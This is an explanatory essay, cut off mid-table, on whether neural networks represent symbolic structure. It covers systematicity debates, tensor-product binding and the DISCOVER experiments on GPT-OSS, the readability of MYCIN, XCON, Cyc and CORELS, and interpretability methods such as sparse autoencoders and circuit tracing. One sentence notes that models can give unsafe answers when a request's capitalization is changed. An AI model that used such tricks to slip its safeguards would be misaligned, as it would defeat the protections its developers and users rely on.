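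On this argument, a network can behave systematically, but nothing about being a network makes it do so. Step 4 needs the same care, because symbol systems can also fail to be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe a grammar where the name "a" may only come first and "b" and "c" may only come later. They reply that this grammar needs an extra rule, which somebody would have to justify, while the systematic version does not. So the argument compares what the two designs produce by default.

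Critics have mostly attacked steps 1 and 5. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, and others that specialized networks are more systematic than the two thought. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations. The most influential was by Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado.

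### Binding words to roles

Suppose a network represents cats by the numbers (1, 2) and dogs by (3, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add their numbers, which gives (4, 3). But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come out as (4, 3). (The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.) Adding numbers for the grammatical roles doesn't help. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the total is (6, 3) whichever animal does the chasing.

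Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying before adding. The tensor product of two lists, written with the sign ⊗, contains every product of a number from the first list and a number from the second. For cats as the subject, it is (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). This step "binds" the word, which Smolensky calls the filler, to its role. The representation of the sentence is then the sum of its bindings:

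| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject binding | cats ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 2, 2) | dogs ⊗ subject = (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object binding | dogs ⊗ object = (3, −3, 1, −1) | cats ⊗ object = (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can calculate the words from them. To find the subject of (4, −2, 3, 1), we multiply the first two numbers by the matching numbers in the subject role (1, 1) and add the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The last two numbers give 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both sums by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is cats. The same steps with the object role give (3, 1), which is dogs.

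Words can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a third for the verb would require longer vectors. If a network has too few units, the bindings interfere with each other and recovery gets gradually worse.

This answers the objection about separate features for John. Cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are both products of the same cats vector, so a network that can build one sentence this way already has what it needs to build the other. Smolensky also rejected step 6. He thought a network that merely ran a symbol system might be faster and cope better with hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as other symbolic AI. He wanted networks to represent symbolic structures but process them in the usual connectionist way, by weighing many soft constraints at once.

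Smolensky had shown that networks can represent structure, but a designer still had to choose the roles and build in the multiplication. He doubted that the learning methods of 1990 could discover such representations of language by themselves. Even if they did, he added, somebody would still have to explain how the representations worked.

### Training networks on new combinations

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether ordinary networks learn to combine words on their own. Their test, SCAN, has about 21,000 commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on some commands and tested them on others.

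When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best result was about 21%. The networks did worst when training included "jump" only by itself but "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of combinations. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. This failure closely resembles the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people don't have. Griffiths and colleagues report that newer network designs alone did not fix the problem.

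In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network to learn new miniature languages from examples. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "kiki" a green disc, and the examples show that "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones. The network has to produce the meaning of "kiki blicket". It receives the examples and the question together as one long string. The words change meaning from one language to the next, so the network can't rely on memorized meanings and has to learn how to infer them from the examples. Its weights stay fixed after training.

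Each practice language had four words for colors and three words for operations, such as repeating a color or swapping two parts. Lake and Baroni then tested the network on languages they had kept out of training. In the examples for these languages, one color word appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, and the question combined it with the operations. They reported that one version of the network was "perfectly systematic", and that another, also trained on people's answers, reproduced human responses well. In their view, this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

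Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the supposedly perfect version again, using Lake and Baroni's own code and example sentences but new questions. They tried 100 random questions with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. One of the questions it often got wrong differed by a single word from a question in the original test. Its accuracy on this question was 62% when green was the held-out color but 16% when yellow was. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%, though neither the color nor the order of the examples should affect accuracy.

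The network also depended heavily on the exact operations it was trained on. Those operations always produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a color once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without operations that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a color four times, although its training had included operations that produce three and five.

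These results refute the claim of perfect systematicity. They are weaker evidence about how networks compare with people, since Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new questions and say only that they expect people would do better. The results also come from a small network trained only on this task. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that GPT-4, a much larger model trained on a wide range of text, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. But that result is from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then.

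### Looking for symbols inside trained networks

All these experiments judge networks by their answers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at the representations instead. Smolensky is one of the four researchers, and their hypothesis is that ordinary networks learn something like his tensor products without anybody building them in. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

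1. The researchers guess which fillers and roles the network uses. For a list of letters, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their positions.
2. They train a very simple second model to imitate the network's internal vectors. This model can only compute W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. In other words, it binds each filler fᵢ to its role rᵢ, adds up the bindings, and then stretches, rotates and shifts the result in a fixed way.
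3. They put the formula's vectors into the original network in place of its own, and count how often the network still gives the right answer.

They first trained ten networks to reverse a list of letters, and all ten learned the task perfectly. When given the formula's vectors, with positions counted from both ends of the list as the roles, the networks still answered correctly at least 99.98% of the time. The networks did very badly with vectors from a formula that recorded which letters were present but not their positions. Across three list tasks and four network designs, average accuracy with the two-ended positions was at least 97%.

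Many versions of the formula failed, which matters because a flexible enough formula could imitate anything. One set of roles identified each letter by its two neighbors. It did worse than the two-ended positions, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21 and therefore many more adjustable numbers. When the researchers trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, where the original positions don't matter, the formula without positions worked well.

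McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They used the largest models from each family that could run on a single graphics chip, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A language model has a separate vector for every word and punctuation mark. The researchers took the vector for the period at the end of a sentence and trained another network to reconstruct the sentence from it. This network perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when the researchers replaced the period's vector with the formula's version. This showed that the language models contained the structure, but not that they used it, since a separate network did the reconstructing.

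The main experiment fixed this. The researchers chose GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI with public weights, and gave it six tasks in four areas where people have traditionally used symbols:

| Area | Example of a task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Computer code | Run a function that puts Q at the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
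| Language | Make "The spy helped the poet" passive | The poet was helped by the spy. |

The other two language tasks were changing the tense of a sentence and turning it into a question. GPT-OSS's accuracy was 76% on the logic problems, 94% on the passive sentences, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. The researchers then replaced its vectors for the problem at every layer with vectors from the formula, leaving only those for the fixed wording of the instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS did almost as well as before. The largest difference in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

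The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each word's vector also contained bindings for the words before it. So GPT-OSS seems to represent much of a sentence's grammar.

If the formula is right, researchers should also be able to change one part of a thought. McCoy and colleagues did this by subtracting the vector for one binding and adding the vector for another. For example, they replaced the 3 with an 8 in GPT-OSS's representation of −2 + 3 × −4, which should change its answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. They could also move a word to a different role. When GPT-OSS read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model went on as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective like this also worked 98% of the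 time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%.

Another experiment addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply about separate features. A network might have one unrelated vector for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object", and DISCOVER could learn both. So the researchers fitted the formula without some combinations of word and position, then tested it on those. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula would match the leftover words to their positions only by chance, which for a sentence with three new combinations means being right one time in six. It did much better for almost every network, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. In the networks where this worked, "scientist" must contribute something similar to the representation in both positions.

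The method has limits. It gives a readable formula only if the researchers guess the roles correctly, whereas a sparse autoencoder, another tool for reading networks, looks for features without such a guess. A short conventional program could solve all of the tasks. The formula also describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them. It is general enough to cover several related binding schemes, so a network that fits it may not be using Smolensky's.

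A network can also have structured representations and still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may give a network neat, structured vectors for the combinations it has seen and nothing reliable for the rest. Their own test doesn't rule this out, because they hid combinations from the formula but not from the networks. Their suggestion would explain how GPT-OSS's internal representations can look so orderly when the networks in SCAN failed so badly.

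### Who is right about symbols

McCoy and colleagues interpret these results in line with "limitivism", a position Smolensky took in 1988, which holds that networks come close to being symbol systems without quite becoming them. They reject both the view that networks have made symbols unnecessary and the view that a successful network simply runs a symbol system. Although the networks seem to work with symbols, McCoy and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a win for Fodor and Pylyshyn.

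Part of their evidence is that the edits worked about 90% of the time rather than always. This is weak evidence, because an edit could also fail if the researchers had guessed the roles slightly wrong. The experiment with periods provides stronger evidence. For complicated sentences, the reconstruction network was right 71% of the time with GPT-OSS's own vectors but 96% with the formula's, although it had trained only on the real ones. If the formula fit the real vectors poorly, using it could hardly improve the results. The real vectors are probably a noisy version of the structure that the formula captures cleanly. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the differences are just noise or help networks with the less orderly parts of language.

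A year earlier, Griffiths and colleagues started from behavior. Psychologists used to infer that people think in symbols because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Networks now do much of this too. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences, and later models can write a proof in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes. So we can't infer from this behavior that people think in symbols. Networks still fail in odd ways, such as giving unsafe answers when someone changes the capitalization of a request. People also make mistakes. Like language models, they judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

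They still see a use for symbols. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and its physical machinery. They think symbols describe the problem well, since language, mathematics and code are symbolic systems and networks show these abilities only after training on them. But they think the claim that symbols also describe the procedure has lost its support. They say researchers need new kinds of evidence to revive it, including a better understanding of what happens inside networks.

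McCoy and Lake helped write that article, and the DISCOVER experiments supply some of the evidence that Griffiths and colleagues call for. The two papers agree that behavior alone cannot settle the question, but they differ about the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues expect mechanisms below the level of symbols to explain most of what happens there, though they allow that the truth may lie in between. McCoy and colleagues say that symbol-like structure is already there, in the representations the network works with. The later paper has better evidence on this point, at least for the orderly tasks it covers.

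Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree with Griffiths and colleagues about what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking. If a language had only four sentences (a sees a, a sees b, b sees a, and b sees b), a network could store them as an unstructured list and use all four perfectly. But if every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four, the list doesn't explain why none has only three. Goodale and Mascarenhas think Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for that explanation, which a network can't provide just by behaving systematically. They are right about the original argument. They also claim that current networks with general-purpose designs don't even behave systematically, but this goes well beyond the evidence, an experiment on one small network.

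The DISCOVER results show that step 5 of the challenge, the claim that a network's representations have no parts, is wrong about these trained networks. But Goodale and Mascarenhas can reply that nothing in the design of GPT-OSS forces its representations to have parts, and that a differently trained network might lack them. The explanation would then have to come from the training. Griffiths and colleagues propose that networks learn this structure because people's language and code are full of it. That may be enough to explain language models, but it is less convincing for people, since children hear roughly 10 to 100 million words and language models train on trillions. And if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that animals without language are systematic too, learning from language cannot fully explain why minds are systematic.

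## How readable rule-based systems were in practice

McCoy and colleagues could read GPT-OSS's vectors only after they had guessed the right formula. In a rule-based system, people can read the formulas directly because people wrote them, and many have concluded that such systems are easier to check and therefore safer. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes this as a common view. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives people some confidence in it, but a transparent system allows further checks, and logic-based systems are usually more transparent than neural networks. Muehlhauser quotes Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of old-fashioned AI "are as nothing compared to" those of newer approaches. Whitby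 reasoned that people can test a neural network on a number of cases and know that it works, but usually will not know exactly how.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagine a bank that uses a learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program is not given anyone's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the applicant) or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used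 to live in very poor areas.

In this story, outside testing exposes the discrimination before anyone reads the program. Reading it then reveals the cause, which the bank needs to know to fix the problem. The example doesn't fit the division between symbolic and connectionist AI very well, because the decision tree and the Bayesian network learn from data too. They are easier to read because their parts stand for things people recognize.

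Muehlhauser himself had doubts about the common view. He thought 200 logical rules might well be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but wasn't sure this would hold for 100,000 of each. People can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of a statement, which they can't necessarily do with a logical system. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the software people use to inspect it.

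### What "readable" can mean

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. Three of them matter for rule-based systems:

- **Following one decision.** A person can work through every step that led to a particular output in a reasonable time.
- **Understanding each part.** Every input, rule and number has a meaning that someone can put into plain words.
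- **Foreseeing the whole.** A person can keep the entire system in mind, and so work out what it would do with any input.

Lipton calls the second property "decomposability" and treats the other two as kinds of "simulatability". Those two need separating because a large decision tree may have thousands of branches, even though each case follows only one short path through them. Lipton also discusses whether people understand the training procedure, a question that doesn't arise for hand-written rules. He concludes that rule-based systems are not inherently readable, because people can keep so little in mind at once that a long list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

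### MYCIN's explanations

MYCIN, the Stanford program for diagnosing infections, is a good test of the common view because its builders wanted doctors to be able to question it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how this worked in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and asked the doctor for the facts its rules required. It stored its goals in a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering a question, MYCIN went one step up the tree and printed the rule that needed the answer. Typing HOW made MYCIN go down the tree to the source of an earlier conclusion.

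In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in a hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category, and the facts already established, including the organism's shape and its reaction to a standard stain. If the infection had not come from a hospital, Rule 037 would give "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brought up Rule 003, which used the category to identify the organism. When the doctor used HOW to ask where the stain result had come from, the program displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

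MYCIN could print its rules in English because its programmers had built them from 60 basic functions, each with a translation template. Its explanations were faithful, since they came from the same rules that produced the advice. So a doctor could trace a single decision from the conclusion back to the facts.

MYCIN's advice was also good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues report a test on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended drugs for every patient. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside experts then judged all the recommendations without knowing that one set came from a computer.

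| Source of the treatment | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most experts approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

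Nobody scored very high, partly because the experts disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the eight experts, but the other four rated that choice unacceptable. Ten cases is also a small sample, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The safe conclusion is that it was about as good as the specialists at this one task. Its builders never ran the hospital trial they had planned, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

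### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. When a user typed WHY, MYCIN answered with the rule that needed a piece of information and the goal that the rule served. It could not explain the medical reason for the tetracycline rule because that reason was not in the program.

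The missing reason matters for safety as well as for teaching. A doctor who knows that the drug stains teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway if no other drug will work against a life-threatening infection. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether it is an absolute ban or a trade-off.

Other reasoning was hidden in the order of the rules and their conditions. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there because the rule's writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but nothing distinguished it from medical evidence. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might just be that somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first.

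Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed, or were slow to come up with reasons. He thought experts stop going through steps that are the same for every patient, so those steps never get into the rules. It is also unclear how much of the missing reasoning to add, since a complete explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. He demonstrated a partial remedy with a program that linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. It could explain, for example, that alcoholism makes it easier for organisms from the mouth to reach the lungs. So people could fix the gap, but only by writing down much more knowledge. Clancey once labeled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but many years later he thought it would have been more accurate to call them the builders' representations of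 what three doctors knew.

The numbers in the rules were also hard to interpret. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of a book about the project, explains that numbers like the 0.8 in Rule 037, which look like probabilities, combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. MYCIN ignored evidence below a threshold of 0.2, and its developers sometimes chose numbers with that threshold in mind. The rules used the same form for definitions, causes, statistical correlations and chance associations. A reader could therefore see what each rule did, but often not what kind of claim it made or why anyone believed it, so MYCIN had the second kind of readability only in part.

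It mostly lacked the third. The same chapter warns that if too many rules apply at once, small pieces of evidence can add up until every hypothesis has a score of 0.99. Nobody could find this problem by reading one rule at a time, because each rule might be reasonable on its own.

### Larger rule bases: XCON and Cyc

XCON was a much larger program in daily commercial use. It turned orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) VAX computers into a complete specification for each machine. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year.

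XCON was hard to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but changing it was getting harder, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

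XCON became harder to change, and DEC was willing to start again in another language. Both are better evidence that it was hard to read than the number of changes alone, since DEC presumably kept bringing out new parts and even a readable system would need updating for those. One likely cause of the difficulty is that the rules affected each other. The clinic's four rules could only add conclusions, but XCON's rules could also modify what earlier rules had put in memory, so a new rule might change the conditions under which many others applied.

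An engineer could in principle follow a single order through XCON, because the specification grew step by step. The individual rules were probably easier to understand than MYCIN's, since they were about hardware that people had designed and could look up. But anyone who edits a rule also needs to predict what else will change, and XCON's maintainers were losing the ability to do this at 6,200 rules, far fewer than Muehlhauser's 100,000.

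Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules, started Cyc in 1984. He believed that expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that dead people don't buy things. He planned to have people write this knowledge in a formal language until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. Lenat's team, which later became the company Cycorp, spent more than 1,000 person-years on the project and entered tens of millions of statements. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became the general-purpose learner Lenat had hoped for. By the time he died in 2023, language models had learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text.

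Cyc could print the chain of statements behind an answer, as MYCIN could, and each statement had a precise meaning in its formal language. But no one could keep tens of millions of statements in mind, so Lenat's team divided them into contexts and required consistency only within each context. "Vampires exist" could then be true in fiction and false elsewhere. This let people work on one part without knowing the rest, but a reader had to know which contexts applied before working out what a statement implied. It is hard to judge how well this worked, because Cycorp kept most of the system private.

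### Models that are readable by design

Even if every system becomes unreadable once it is large enough, many decisions don't require a large one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, banks and hospitals should use models simple enough to read. A black box is a model that people can't inspect because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. The usual alternative is to build a second model that explains the black box, but Rudin points out that if the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time. Even when they agree, they may be using different information.

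Her main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following model from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
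3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list has all three kinds of readability. It looks as if a person wrote it, but CORELS learned it from the data by searching for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm took less than a minute to find the best possible list for the Florida data and prove that no other list was better.

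This model and COMPAS had about the same rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Florida data. The simple model is also harder to misuse. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of the answers they enter, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Anyone who reads the simple model can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores it too, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

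But COMPAS is a secret formula that experts designed by hand, not a neural network. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. With 130 inputs, it was no more accurate than three rules, but that result is little evidence about neural networks.

A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a readable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that the readable models in the competition performed as well as the black boxes. Her team's model was "additive", which means that it calculated the score by adding up a separate contribution from each piece of information about a borrower.

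Models of this kind can reveal dangerous mistakes. Lipton describes a model that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, patients with asthma might have lost the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because the model was additive, so they could look at the effect of asthma separately. A hospital that tested only for accuracy could have missed it, since the prediction fit the records.

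Rudin conjectures that readable models so often do well because limited data usually leaves many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Finding that simple model can still take a lot of computation and expert work.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, debt and prior offenses. People did much of the analysis when they chose those columns. A photograph has only pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be useless. For images, Rudin's group builds neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its throat resembles that of a sparrow in a training photograph. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary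 ones they are based on. They show people which parts of the picture affected the classification and what those parts were compared with. But the layers that compute similarity are still those of an ordinary neural network, and nobody can read them like a list of rules.

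## How neural networks are read today

A language model's behavior comes from training, not from rules that a person wrote. By contrast, as Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei points out, a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because someone programmed it to. To understand how a language model works, researchers have to examine the inside of the trained network. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

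An obvious way to start reading a network is to examine its individual units, or neurons. In the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues, one hidden unit mostly separated English from Italian people, and researchers hoped to find equally clear units in large networks. But many units seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

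### More features than units

For years the leading explanation has been superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a unit of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which squeeze a list of features f into a shorter list of numbers x and then try to recover it:

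x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The first line adds together one arrow for each active feature. The second measures how far x points along each arrow, and the ReLU turns negative results into 0.

Suppose a network has two units and three features, which stand for cats, bread and law. It can use three arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for bread and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. With b at 0, this happens:

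| Active features | The two units | Before the ReLU (cats, bread, law) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bread | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cats and bread | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature is recovered exactly because the ReLU removes the interference. Two features active at once come out at half strength, and three cancel completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle goes wrong on those. A network that gave cats and bread a unit each and ignored law would go wrong on 5%. If each feature were active half the time, the triangle and the network that ignores law would both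 go wrong on half of the inputs.

Each unit in the triangle represents more than one feature. The first is positive for cats and negative for bread and law, and the second is positive for bread and negative for law. Someone who studied the units one at a time would be puzzled, even though each feature has a definite direction.

Toy networks learned this triangle in training, along with opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and they switched abruptly between storing features in superposition and not. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that networks fit in more features by making their arrows nearly perpendicular, which keeps interference small. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of such arrows. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

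### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without a list of features to start from. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns from the activations of the first:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer, which form a list of numbers for each word or part of a word.
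2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, the code a = ReLU(Wₑx + b). Most of its entries are 0, and each entry stands for one possible feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the code. It computes x̂ = W_d a, which adds up one arrow for each entry that isn't 0.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a).

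The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the triangle shows why it is needed. If the two units' activations are (1, 0), the code (1, 0, 0) reconstructs them exactly, with cats as the only active feature. The code (2, 1, 1) does too, because the three arrows add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first code and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which a person can read. A larger λ gives sparser codes that reconstruct the activations less accurately.

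The features come without labels, so a person or another AI model looks at the passages where each feature is most active and guesses what those passages have in common. Researchers can then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature inside the language model and checking whether the output changes as the label implies.

A feature's label can make it sound more specific than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature for "God" in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. A feature with a label like this might also be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. The same overview reports that teams who mapped the same model got different maps. This is a serious problem for the view that features are the network's real parts, since two accurate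 lists of those parts should match.

There is also far too much to read. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Three researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. One test transcript contained the wrong answer 95 for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged version were about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. But averaging loses detail. When the judge had to use the features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time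 with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

### From features to circuits

A list of active features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. To explain this, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of features that influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw the circuits for a single prompt as an "attribution graph".

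They first train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to part of the network and approximates that part's output. Here that part is the layers that process each word separately, and the transcoder uses sparse features in place of their neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. The researchers then replace those layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model".

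Two adjustments make the replacement model usable on a given prompt. The researchers add a correction wherever its numbers differ from the original's, and they mark the corrections as errors that nobody can interpret. They also freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, at the settings it had in the original model. After that, the input to each feature is a simple sum, in which every earlier feature contributes

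contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The graph has an arrow for each contribution, so a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes, while the share of the behavior that the graph explains falls by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people group similar ones by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku completed it correctly with "Austin". It could have done this by repeating a memorized sentence or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the output "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from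 Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in Haiku itself. If the answer really depended on a Texas step, changing that step should change the answer. They repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas to find Haiku's features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt and intervened:

| Intervention in Haiku | What changed |
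|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the output became another state's capital |
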